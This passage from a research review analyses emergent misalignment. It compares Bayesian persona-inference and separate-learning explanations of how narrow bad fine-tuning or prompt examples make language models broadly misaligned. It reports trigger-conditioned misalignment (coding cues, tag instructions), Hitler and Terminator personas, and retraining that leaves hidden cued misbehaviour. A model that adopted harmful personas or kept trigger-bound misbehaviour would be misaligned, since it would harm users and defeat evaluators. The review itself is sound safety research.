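Predicting the held-out data was an easier test than the high correlations suggest. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model instead of measuring the prior or the evidence beforehand. The held-out data came from other steering strengths, but with the same personas and numbers of examples. A high correlation is also easy to achieve when the probabilities run from near 0% to near 100%. It can't identify the exact curve, because a suitably scaled cumulative normal curve never differs from the logistic curve by more than about one percentage point.

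The exponent α is a more serious problem, because Bayes' rule requires it to be zero if the examples are independent given the persona. Bigelow and colleagues based the correction on the observed shape of learning curves, not on an account of how the examples depend on each other, so a different correction might work too. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested models on dice rolls and other random processes whose probabilities changed over time. The models' updates resembled Bayesian ones, but a rule that gradually gives older evidence less weight described them better.

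The forgetting correction and the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, γN^(1−α), make different predictions for long prompts. Suppose each new example reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%. Even an endless prompt would then supply only as much evidence as 20 fresh examples, so a sufficiently rare persona would never take over. Under the formula, with α below 1, the evidence has no upper limit. Forgetting also gives recent examples more weight, whereas the formula depends only on the number of examples. Placing the same contradicting examples first in some prompts and last in others would help decide between the two corrections.

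Bigelow and colleagues also fit their formula to averages, which they say it describes better than raw data. They compare this to groups of people whose combined judgments are better than those of individuals. As with averages over training runs, the smooth curve could hide abrupt switches that happen at different doses for different prompts.

Shared-direction learning leads to the same equation without assuming that the model infers anything about a speaker. Suppose each example moves the model's activations along one direction, by a little less each time, and steering moves them further along the same direction. If the log-odds of a matching answer depend on the total movement, the two effects add. Bigelow and colleagues assume such a direction when they derive the steering term. Their results therefore support the existence of the direction, but don't show whether the examples move the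 activations along it by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

The formula also works when the model has no character to infer. In another experiment, the model had to learn from examples that rearranged the meanings of the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral" for sentences about finance. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with held-out data. The persona experiments took their test questions from the same sets as their examples, so they show how a model learns a narrow behavior but not how it generalizes to unrelated topics.

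A stronger test would vary how much each example reveals about the persona, measured by prompting the original model to play each character. If the model infers the persona from the examples, prompts with more revealing examples should have a larger γ, by an amount predictable from those measurements. Bigelow and colleagues found a hint of this in narcissism, which responded less to steering than the other personas and needed more examples. They suggest that its examples may carry a weaker signal, but a weaker internal direction would have the same effect.

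### Bayesian formulas and their rivals

Arora and colleagues compared a Bayesian formula with three alternatives that don't involve inference. The Bayesian formula averages the next answer's probability under two possible sources, weighting each by that source's posterior probability. The first alternative is a power law, in which the error falls in proportion to a power of the number of examples. The second is a power law with a limit on the initial error, and the third is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of examples. The table gives each formula's average error as a percentage of the average measured value.

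| Formula | Small models, fitted to all points | Small models, predicted from the first 5% | Real language models, fitted to all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

All four formulas described the small models' complete curves about equally well, but the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning. Its fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five artificial sources, which had appeared equally often in training. This agreement is stronger support than a close fit, since the researchers knew the correct priors independently.

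The real models were seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, tested on tasks that included reasoning questions and yes-or-no persona questions. Most differences between formulas were not statistically significant, although the logistic formula had a small, significant advantage over the Bayesian one. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because the other formulas fit equally well. For emergent misalignment, the prediction test would be the most useful one to repeat, by fitting each formula to the first few doses and checking which one predicts the threshold.

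Researchers can also test for Bayesian updating without fitting a curve. Falck and colleagues had models generate further examples of their own before making a prediction. For a Bayesian learner, this should not change the prediction on average, because its own output contains no new information about the world. The models' predictions met this condition when they generated only a few examples, but drifted when they generated many. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would.

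Larger and more capable language models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update their probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this in five families of models without post-training. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate the rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. A Bayesian formula can therefore describe an average learning curve well even though the individual updates break the rule.

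### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

Berczi and colleagues also put the facts about Hitler from their fine-tuning experiments, described earlier, into prompts. They gave a model details such as his favorite music and daily habits, then asked it either a question about its identity or an unrelated one, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time with about six facts in the prompt, and almost always with 15. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74, partly because the persona had little effect on many of the questions about AI and society. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve, but its identification rate leveled off at about 90% and its alignment score stayed above 70.

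In both models, alignment fell over the same range of doses in which identification rose. A choice between two characters predicts this, since a single posterior should change every answer at the same dose. The pattern is harder to explain through separate behaviors, because a taste in music has little to do with plans for ruling the world. However, the model could have associated both with Hitler without concluding anything about itself.

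The required dose depends on both the model and the character. When the examples came from the *Terminator* films, GPT-4.1 gave answers typical of the killer robot about 44% of the time after a single example. Llama, which was more susceptible to the Hitler facts, did so only about 30% of the time after 32 examples. Persona inference is consistent with this if the two characters have different priors in each model, but nobody measured those priors in advance.

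In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a prompt containing eight answers with risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, then asked it 64 broad questions. The answers appeared either as examples of an assistant's responses, followed by an empty space for the next response, or as excerpts from documents. The assistant examples produced about 30 percentage points more misalignment than the excerpts, which produced less than 1%. Much of the misalignment was unrelated to the advice. On 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime, the misalignment rate was 28.6% after assistant examples with financial advice and 31.4% after those with sports advice.

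Other models were less susceptible. Eight financial examples made Grok 4.1 misaligned 10.9% of the time, and a smaller test found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Most of the open Qwen and Mistral models that Liu and colleagues tested refused to answer or became incoherent instead of copying the advice, even with 128 examples.

Persona inference can explain the difference between examples and excerpts. Bad advice in a document is evidence about the document's writer, so it shouldn't change the model's view of the assistant. By the same reasoning, bad answers in the assistant's own earlier turns should have a strong effect. But when Liu and colleagues put bad answers in those turns and ended with a neutral message, Gemini and Grok each gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time.

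An explicit request to continue the earlier style had a much larger effect, raising Gemini's rate of misaligned answers to between 46% and 52% after bad answers in the assistant's turns. In a separate test with financial excerpts, a similar request raised the rate from 0% to 68%, but it had no effect when the excerpts contained safe advice. Gemini seems to follow a bad pattern when asked to, whoever produced the pattern. Grok's behavior fits persona inference somewhat better. When asked to continue, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after bad financial advice from the assistant, but only 1.0% of the time after the same advice from a software tool.

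Liu and colleagues also measured how Gemini's rate of misalignment changed with the number of examples in the prompt, excluding incoherent answers. The false beliefs are incorrect factual claims without harmful advice.

| Examples in the prompt | Misaligned after false beliefs | Misaligned after risky financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 39.7% |
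| 16 | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| 32 | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| 48 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 64 | 12.7% | 7.8% |

The false-belief results rise and level off, which a posterior with a low plateau could produce. The decline in the financial results doesn't fit, because if every example favors the bad character, more examples should never make that character less likely. Refusals became more common in the longer prompts, so Gemini may have recognized an attempt to manipulate it. A Bayesian could add this possibility as a third hypothesis, that the examples are evidence about the user and not the assistant. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, and they caution that the decline could come from the particular examples or the length of the prompt.

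The first two financial examples raised Gemini's rate of misaligned answers to 40.6%. With no examples, it gave none in 256 attempts, so its true rate was probably below 1.5%. An increase from 1.5% to 40.6% adds 3.8 nats to the log-odds, or 1.9 nats per example. In fine-tuning, by contrast, Paulo and colleagues saw little misalignment after 59 bad examples. The two experiments used different models and subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can respond much more strongly to an example in its prompt than to one in its training data.

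### From prompts to weight updates

Berczi and colleagues propose that prompts and fine-tuning change the same log-odds. Fine-tuning would alter the model's starting point, and examples in the prompt would then add evidence. If so, a fine-tuned model should need fewer examples to adopt a persona, but its curve should otherwise be unchanged. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, b would change while γ and α stayed the same. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of a model on different numbers of facts and measuring each copy's prompt curve. Berczi and colleagues plan to fit such joint curves.

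Some evidence supports the proposal. In the small models of Arora and colleagues, a little fine-tuning shifted the priors but barely affected what the models knew about each source. Their fits to Llama 3.1 8B suggest that instruction tuning likewise made unsafe behavior less probable at the start, but that enough examples in a prompt could still bring it back. More extensive fine-tuning of the small models also changed the probabilities they gave to text from each source. A large training dose could therefore change γ as well as b.

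Berczi and colleagues used ordinary assistant answers to counteract fine-tuning on the Hitler facts. In copies trained on one or two passes through the facts, adding only four or eight such answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers suggest that the question-and-answer format's resemblance to the training data affected the model before the content of the answers had much influence. A posterior based only on content would have made that identification less likely starting with the first answer, so this initial rise is closer to conditional misalignment.

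In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a model learn to sort pairs of numbers into two groups with meaningless labels. For each number of examples, they put the examples in a prompt and, separately, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. Llama3-8B learned at a similar speed and reached similar accuracy with both methods.

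However, the model generalized differently from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, it was more likely to compare the numbers by size, even when this was not the rule. When the examples alternated strictly between the two labels, it continued the alternation regardless of the numbers. Fine-tuning made the model's answers more confident and collapsed its internal representations into two clusters, one for each label. With examples in the prompt, the representations kept much more information about the individual numbers. This task involved no character or broad behavior, but it shows that similar dose-response curves can come from different internal changes.

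A model may also treat a persona in its prompt as a role to play. A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes discussed the person in the examples instead of answering as him. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that personas from prompts are largely role-play. In their early experiments, personas from fine-tuning seemed less like role-play. If so, the prompt curve could be a real posterior over what the user wants rather than over what the assistant is like.

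The clearest mismatch between fine-tuning and prompting comes from the archaic bird names. Fine-tuning on them gave a model a nineteenth-century outlook, but when Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 of these examples in a prompt, the model's persona showed essentially no change. The researchers suggest that a prompt needs to point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pre-training data. But if fine-tuning selects from the same set of characters, it should face the same limit. Either the prompts contained too little evidence, or fine-tuning can produce a broad change that inference from the same examples would not.

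## Mixing in good examples and retraining on them afterwards

Real training data rarely consist of bad answers alone, so the fine-tuning experiments closest to practice mix bad answers with good ones. Most of them keep the total number of examples fixed and vary the fraction that is bad. In a data set of 6,000, raising that fraction from 25% to 75% adds 3,000 bad examples and removes 3,000 good ones, so the resulting curve can't show which change mattered. In the two-character model, the numbers of good and bad answers both matter if the good answers contradict the bad character, but only the number of bad answers matters if the good ones are neutral.

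It also matters whether the good and bad answers share a subject. If half of the medical answers in the training data are wrong, the model can't predict from a question which kind of answer comes next. If all the programs are insecure and all the conversations are helpful, the model can predict this from the request, so it can learn a character who is bad in some situations and good in others.

### Good and bad answers on the same subject

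Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and another mixed correct with subtly incorrect health advice. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was incorrect, whereas 75% of the code had to be insecure, and even then the effect was mild.

The two-character model can explain why code needs a larger fraction. The critical fraction was 10% for the earlier pair of assistants, one of which gave bad answers one time in a thousand and the other half the time. But if honest programmers left a vulnerability in 30% of their programs and malicious ones in 99%, the critical fraction would be 78%, because a vulnerability would be only weak evidence of malice, while a secure program would be strong evidence of honesty. It is harder to explain why the effect is mild. With 6,000 examples, the illustrative transition is only about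 one percentage point wide, so nearly every mixture should leave the fine-tuned model either aligned or as misaligned as it can get.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* tests five mixtures in each of four subjects, again with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. Its tables show almost no broad misalignment until well over half of the answers are incorrect, although the paper warns in its conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety once 10% of the data are. The table below gives the results for legal advice, where the errors were either obvious or subtle.

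| Incorrect answers in the data | Harmful legal answers, obvious errors | Broad misalignment, obvious errors | Harmful legal answers, subtle errors | Broad misalignment, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 37% | 2.3% | 9% | 0% |
| 90% | 87% | 29.7% | 76% | 46.5% |

Financial advice produced a similar pattern. Broad misalignment was zero up to 50% incorrect data, between 5% and 10% at 75%, and 22.5% or 38.9% at 90%, depending on the type of error. Models trained on code showed no broad misalignment in any mixture, although the share of poor or harmful programs rose from 3% to 49%. (The alignment table for health repeats the finance figures row for row, so it can't be used.)

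These curves rule out a critical fraction of 10%, at which one incorrect answer would outweigh nine correct ones. They also rise later than the simplest form of persona inference predicts. A critical fraction above one half means that a good answer counts for more than a bad one. This is plausible for code, where honest people often make mistakes, but less so for legal advice, since a good assistant very rarely gives harmful advice.

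The way the researchers sampled the answers may explain the late rise. They tested the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. A model that had learned to give bad answers 25% of the time would usually give good ones at this setting, and the bad answers would appear only when they became more probable than the good ones. Proportional learning would then look like a threshold near one half. Sampling the same models at temperature 1 would show whether the threshold comes from the models or from how they were measured.

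At the 90% dose, subtle errors caused more broad misalignment than obvious ones, even though they produced fewer harmful legal answers. If broad misalignment depended only on how well a model had learned the narrow behavior, obvious errors should have caused more of it. Wang and colleagues observed a smaller difference in the same direction and offer a partial explanation. Their obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, and models trained on them gave more satirical answers, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Features related to sarcasm were also more active in these models. Obvious errors may therefore suggest that the writer is joking, and subtle ones that the writer intends to deceive.

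Comparing two experiments suggests that good answers protect a model rather than merely taking the place of bad ones, as both persona inference and the accumulation of narrow behaviors predict. Paulo and colleagues needed only about 295 bad examples, with no good ones, to make OLMo 3 7B as misaligned as the full data set did. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a 5% mixture, with 300 bad examples and 5,700 good ones, and it showed no misalignment. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and training methods all differ.

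An example's effect also depends on more than whether it is good or bad. In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues trained a model on half good and half bad career advice, then removed examples according to one of two scores and trained again. One score came from WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, and separated good from bad advice almost perfectly. The other estimated each example's influence on misalignment and separated them noticeably less well, yet removing data by this score worked better. Two mixtures with the same fraction of bad examples can therefore have quite different effects, and a curve over fractions will depend on which bad examples the researchers used.

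### Activations that move before behavior does

Wang and colleagues also tracked the "toxic persona" feature across their mixtures. Its activity increased substantially when only 5% of the data were bad, for both code and health advice, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The researchers suggest using such features as an early warning.

The two-character model predicts a change in the opposite direction. Below the critical fraction, good answers outweigh bad ones, so fine-tuning should make the bad character less likely. With 300 bad examples at 0.05 nats each and 5,700 good ones at 0.02 nats each, the log-odds of the bad character would fall from −9 to −108. If the feature measures those odds, it should have become less active.

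Assuming a speaker with an unknown error rate fits better, because 5% bad data would raise the estimated error rate of a speaker who had seemed almost perfect. Ordinary training would produce the same rise without any inference about a speaker. When a model already assigns high probability to good answers, another good answer barely changes its weights, but a bad one changes them considerably. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of bad answers until it roughly matches their frequency in the data.

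An exploratory experiment on smaller models found a similar gap between activations and behavior. The researcher fine-tuned Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad, and measured how far each model's layer 12 activations had moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations had moved 28% as far as they did with 100% bad advice. With 10%, they had moved 45% as far.

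Judges that read the models' answers to open-ended questions detected no clear change until the dose reached 100%. An automated search then found more revealing questions, such as those that offered fixed choices or raised the stakes. With these questions, the judges detected misalignment at 50%, still far above the dose at which the activations had shifted.

A gap like this can arise without a hidden threshold. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer are −9.2 in the model trained on good advice and −0.4 in the fully bad one (a misalignment rate of 40%). A model that has moved 28% of the way would give a bad answer about once in 850 attempts, and one that has moved 45% of the way, about once in 190. A judge who reads a few hundred answers would find almost none. The argument applies equally whether the log-odds describe a character or a single behavior.

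The shape of the internal curve is more informative. In the two-character model, the difference in log-odds from a model trained only on good advice is proportional to the bad fraction, so a 5% dose should move a model 5% of the way to one trained only on bad advice. The measured 28% is closer to the exponential approach in the linear model of separate learning, where a curve that reaches 28% at a 5% dose would reach 48% at 10%. But the 28% is an activation distance, which may not be proportional to log-odds. The distance also has no direction, so part of it could be the ordinary variation between models trained on different samples of good advice.

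Activations can change for reasons unrelated to character. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after narrow training as they read the first few words of random web pages. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference in activations corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista, the model drifted into investment advice. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces.

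A general shift in activations at a low dose might therefore reflect the topic of the training data. This is less of a concern for the Llama results, because the comparison model was also trained on medical advice, but the shift could still reflect differences in tone or length. The toxic persona feature is more specific, since adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned behavior. The evidence would be stronger if a test showed that the feature does not also rise after training on harmless answers in an unusual style.

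### Good examples on other subjects

A model behaves quite differently when the request indicates whether the answer will be bad. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this with recipes in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Every fish or seafood recipe in their data contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and all other recipes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned recipes. Then they asked the models the eight standard questions that test for misalignment, both in their usual form and with a reference to fish or the sea.

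After training on 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The difference between the usual questions and the fishing and maritime ones was smaller in GPT-4.1. The main text gives a rate of zero on the usual questions for every mixture, but the appendix shows some misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 even with 10% poisoned recipes.

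A Bayesian comparing a cook who poisons a random 20% of dishes with one who poisons only fish dishes would quickly favor the second, narrower character. Each recipe in the 20% mixture favors the fish poisoner by 0.5 nats on average, so 14 recipes would make the two equally likely even if the fish poisoner were a thousand times rarer at the start. The first few safe dishes would rule out a cook who poisons everything even sooner.

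Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. The chat requests came from a public data set, and GPT-4.1 wrote helpful answers to them. After fine-tuning, they asked the model the eight questions with and without a coding cue. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Each rate in the table is an average over the eight questions and three training runs.

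| Model | No cue, up to 90% insecure code | Coding cue, 20% insecure code | Coding cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Two characters can't produce these results if each behaves the same way in every context. To keep the bad character unlikely at a 90% dose, one friendly conversation would have to outweigh about nine insecure programs. But then the model should also behave well when it formats its answer as a Python string. Explaining the results requires at least a conditional character, who is bad in settings that resemble the coding data and good elsewhere.

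The rate of misalignment with the cue should then depend on the number of insecure programs, however much chat the data also contain, because chat answers give no evidence of how this character behaves around code. The rate without the cue should depend on the balance between insecure programs and chat. GPT-4o's results with the cue fit this prediction. The rate barely changed between 20% and 90% insecure code, as if it had already plateaued, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%. A cleaner test would hold the number of insecure programs constant and add chat.

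Separate learning can explain the same pattern. The usual test questions are chat requests, so the chat examples directly train good answers to them. The cue makes a question look more like the programming tasks. Results with other cues support this role of similarity, since placing a question inside a code template raised misalignment more than adding a note that the user was a Python programmer.

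The breadth of the misbehavior is harder to explain by separate learning. A formatting instruction changed how the models answered questions about marriage, gender roles and ruling the world, none of which appeared in the code. Overlap could account for this only if the format of a request mattered more than its subject, and there is some evidence that it does. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spread more strongly to requests for the same kind of task, such as advice or a summary, than to requests about the same subject.

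Dubiński and colleagues propose that training reduces error in two ways, by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching the model tendencies tied to features such as code templates. Good chat data counteract the general shift but leave most of the context-specific learning in place. This explanation works whether the tendencies belong to a character or are separate behaviors. The pattern also extends beyond OpenAI's models and beyond code, since DeepSeek-V3.1 learned similar conditional misalignment from both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

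Results for individual questions are hard to explain under either account. When GPT-4o was given the coding cue and a user offered to grant it one wish, its rate of misaligned answers rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased. Dubiński and colleagues checked this with six training runs at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest points didn't overlap. Under persona inference, replacing good examples with bad ones should never make a bad character less likely, and under the accumulation account it should never lower the score of a bad behavior.

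One possible explanation is that a third kind of answer competes with the other two. A model trained almost entirely on programs may respond to a coding cue by writing a program, which a judge wouldn't normally count as a misaligned wish. Persona inference would have to include a character who mostly writes code, and separate learning would have to include code-writing as another behavior. Either addition would be reasonable, and researchers could test it by plotting the share of answers that contain code against the dose. They would miss the problem if they looked only at the average over the eight questions, because that average rose steadily.

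### A trigger without good examples

Good examples aren't always necessary to confine misalignment to a particular context. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on harmful medical advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every training answer did so. Saxena then tested the models on the same eight general questions with and without the instruction.

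| Model | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Without tags in the training data, the same kind of advice made 9.5% to 23.5% of answers misaligned. The tags therefore confined the misalignment but didn't prevent it. The instruction didn't need its exact wording to work. For Qwen, two paraphrases about the tags gave rates of 11.2% and 10.0%, about half the rate with the original wording. In another version, the training requests told the model to begin with the phrase "it looks like a duck", and a test instruction about quacking like a duck worked at least as well as the original.

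This is a problem for the simplest persona explanation. If every training example has tags, a character who is bad everywhere and one who is bad only between tags predict the data equally well, so the model's prior should determine which one it learns. A person who gives dangerous advice in general seems far more likely than one who does so only when asked to use tags, so the misalignment should have spread to prompts without tags. The models instead behaved as if the tags mattered and the medical subject didn't, although a doctor who is bad only at medicine is a much more natural character.

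A defender could answer that an odd formatting request suggests a game or special mode in which the usual assistant isn't speaking. Overlap offers a simpler explanation. The instruction comes at the end of the request, just before the answer, and every bad answer begins with the start tag. The model may learn to give bad answers after a start tag, which it never writes without the instruction. Asking medical questions without the tags would help test this. If the model gave good medical advice too, the tags would be controlling even the narrow behavior.

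Saxena also varied the amount of good data while keeping the number of harmful examples fixed, which separates the effect of that number from the effect of the harmful fraction. The medical data contained 1,247 harmful examples and 423 good ones. As Saxena added more of the good examples, from none to all, Qwen's misalignment rate with the trigger fell gradually from 22.8% to 18.5%. Each rate came from 400 answers, so chance could explain the difference. The result is consistent with the prediction that good data without the trigger hardly affect behavior with it. However, the test covered only a narrow range of harmful fractions, because about 75% of the data were harmful even with all the good examples included.

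The trigger contained misalignment less well for financial advice. With no good data, 16.3% of Qwen's answers were misaligned without the trigger, compared with 40.0% with it. Adding a small amount of good financial advice reduced the rate without the trigger to 2.5%. This fits the idea that the model had learned a character that is bad only when the trigger is present, but training hadn't yet ruled out one that is bad in general. The reported finance rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

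### Retraining on good examples

A developer who discovers misalignment after training can continue training the model on good examples. Wang and colleagues did this with a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. That is about 140 good examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

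The two-character model with constant evidence greatly overestimates how many good examples are needed. After 6,000 bad examples at 0.05 nats each, it predicts that returning to the threshold would take more than 14,000 good ones at 0.02 nats each, about a hundred times the observed number. Limited evidence could explain the difference, because the 6,000 programs all came from the same kind of source. If together they supplied only 12 nats, the log-odds would end at +2.8, and 140 good examples would bring them back to zero. A conditional character could also explain the result, since retraining would only have to undo the inference that the assistant is bad everywhere.

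The behavior that remained after retraining favors the conditional character. The model retrained on health advice and the one retrained on secure code both almost stopped giving misaligned answers to general questions, but the first wrote insecure code more often. The health advice removed most of the broad effect but less of the narrow one. Separate learning also predicts this, because health advice has more in common with general questions than with programming.

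Askin and colleagues tested more combinations. They built data sets for 12 pairings of a subject (medicine, finance or sports) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summaries). They misaligned models by training them on bad answers from one pairing, then retrained them on good answers from each of the 12. Whichever pairing had caused the misalignment, most of the good data sets reduced it to nearly zero on a broad set of 240 questions.

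This uniformity favors persona inference. If overlap controls how far bad behavior spreads, it should also control how far good behavior spreads, and summaries of sports articles should do little to correct bad medical advice. A good character, by contrast, would behave well everywhere. But when rates are close to zero, this test can't distinguish a model that gives a bad answer once in a thousand attempts from one that does so once in a million. Measuring log-probabilities after a few dozen good examples would show whether some data sets correct the model faster than others.

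Small counts of good examples can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist a second round of bad training, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. The difference in length could also have helped the model distinguish the good data from the bad. Retraining curves should therefore report the number of words as well as the number of examples.

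Dubiński and colleagues tested whether retraining also removes misalignment that appears only with a cue. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Misalignment fell as the number of chat examples increased, both with and without the coding cue. After 10,000 examples, it was about 0.1% on the usual questions but 0.41% with the cue. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o when the good examples came from another public data set. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained with the cue even after about 43,000 chat examples.

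Although 0.41% is a low rate, it shows that a model can pass the usual test without returning to its original state. It also provides a rough test of whether the order of the examples matters. Combining the 6,000 insecure programs with the 10,000 chat examples would give a data set with 37.5% insecure code. In the mixing experiments, GPT-4o's average rate with the coding cue was 22.3% at a 20% dose and 25.0% at 90%, so training on the shuffled data set should produce a rate of roughly 20% to 25%. When all the chat examples came last, the rate was 0.41%.

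A posterior that doesn't depend on the order of the examples can't explain a fiftyfold difference. Some of the gap may come from the second training run, which started with a fresh learning-rate schedule and added more updates than a single mixed run would have. But an ideal reasoner's conclusions wouldn't depend on those details of the optimization. Persona inference would again need the added assumption that recent examples count for more. Separate learning doesn't need it, because each update starts from the weights that the previous updates produced.

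When good and bad examples are mixed together, learning what distinguishes them reduces the model's error throughout training. If the good examples come later, no bad ones remain to preserve the distinction, and the bad behavior fades even in settings that resemble the code. A few bad examples scattered through a large data set may therefore leave more conditional misalignment than a larger number followed by clean data.

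### Which good examples protect a model

Most mixing experiments don't measure how strongly their good examples count as evidence against a bad character. One exception, described by Dubiński and colleagues, is a study by Kaczér and colleagues (2026) that compared several ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. The most effective was to add ordinary instruction-following examples that were especially likely under an aligned model and unlikely under a misaligned one. These examples exactly fit this report's definition of contradicting examples.

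The success of this method is consistent with persona inference but doesn't rule out other explanations. If a misaligned model assigns an answer low probability, training on that answer will also push its weights strongly away from misalignment, whether or not the model infers a persona. A useful experiment would compare three sets of filler with the same length and number of examples: one equally likely under the aligned and misaligned models, one that moderately contradicts misalignment, and one that strongly contradicts it. If protection increased in proportion to the measured evidence, and the neutral filler offered none, a researcher could predict the critical fraction before training.

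*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing in unrelated text sometimes made it harder for a model to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A drop in misalignment after adding neutral filler could therefore mean that the model learned less from the bad examples. To check this, researchers would need to measure bad behavior both on the training topic and elsewhere, and compare models that learned the bad behavior on the training topic equally well.

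The two-character model also predicts that the transition becomes steeper as the data set grows. The curves from Wang and colleagues and *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* can't test this because they all come from sets of 6,000 examples. Researchers could repeat the mixtures with 600 examples, going through them ten times to keep the number of updates equal. Keeping the good and bad answers on the same subject would prevent the language model from using the subject as a cue.

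## Keeping the behavior and changing what it implies about the speaker

Mixing good examples with bad ones changes both the behaviors a model is trained on and the evidence about its character. A cleaner test keeps the training answers the same and changes only what they imply about the speaker. For example, a programmer who hides a vulnerability in a customer's software is probably malicious, while one who writes the same code for a security class is probably just helping a teacher. If training examples act as evidence, these two cases should affect a model very differently.

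### How the curve should move

In the two-character model, changing what the examples imply about the speaker changes d, the evidence per example, but not the prior. Halving d should therefore double both the threshold and the transition width, which stretches the curve along the dose axis without changing its plateau. The curves for all framings should coincide when plotted against nd, the total evidence in nats. The table shows the stretching for prior odds of 1 to 10,000.

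| Evidence per example (nats) | Dose for 10% | Threshold | Dose for 90% | Probability of the bad character after 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 140 | 184 | 228 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 701 | 921 | 1,141 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 7,013 | 9,210 | 11,408 | 4% |
| 0 | none | none | none | 0.01% |

This holds only if training uses the same share of the evidence under each framing. If total evidence grows with the square root of the dose, halving the evidence in each example quadruples the threshold dose instead of doubling it, but the curves still coincide when plotted against total evidence.

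The accumulation account predicts little change in the curve, because identical answers should strengthen the same behaviors. However, researchers usually change the implication by changing the prompt, and the prompt can affect learning without any inference about a speaker. A request for insecure code makes insecure code more likely before training, which leaves less error to correct, and the size of each update is proportional to that error. If the model would write a flawed program 0.01% of the time without the request and 90% of the time with it, the initial update is about a tenth as large with the request. The model would then need more examples to reach the same level of misbehavior, which would also stretch the curve. The model may also tie the behavior to the wording of the prompt. Misbehavior on ordinary questions would then level off at a low rate, even with more data, and would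 return when a prompt used that wording.

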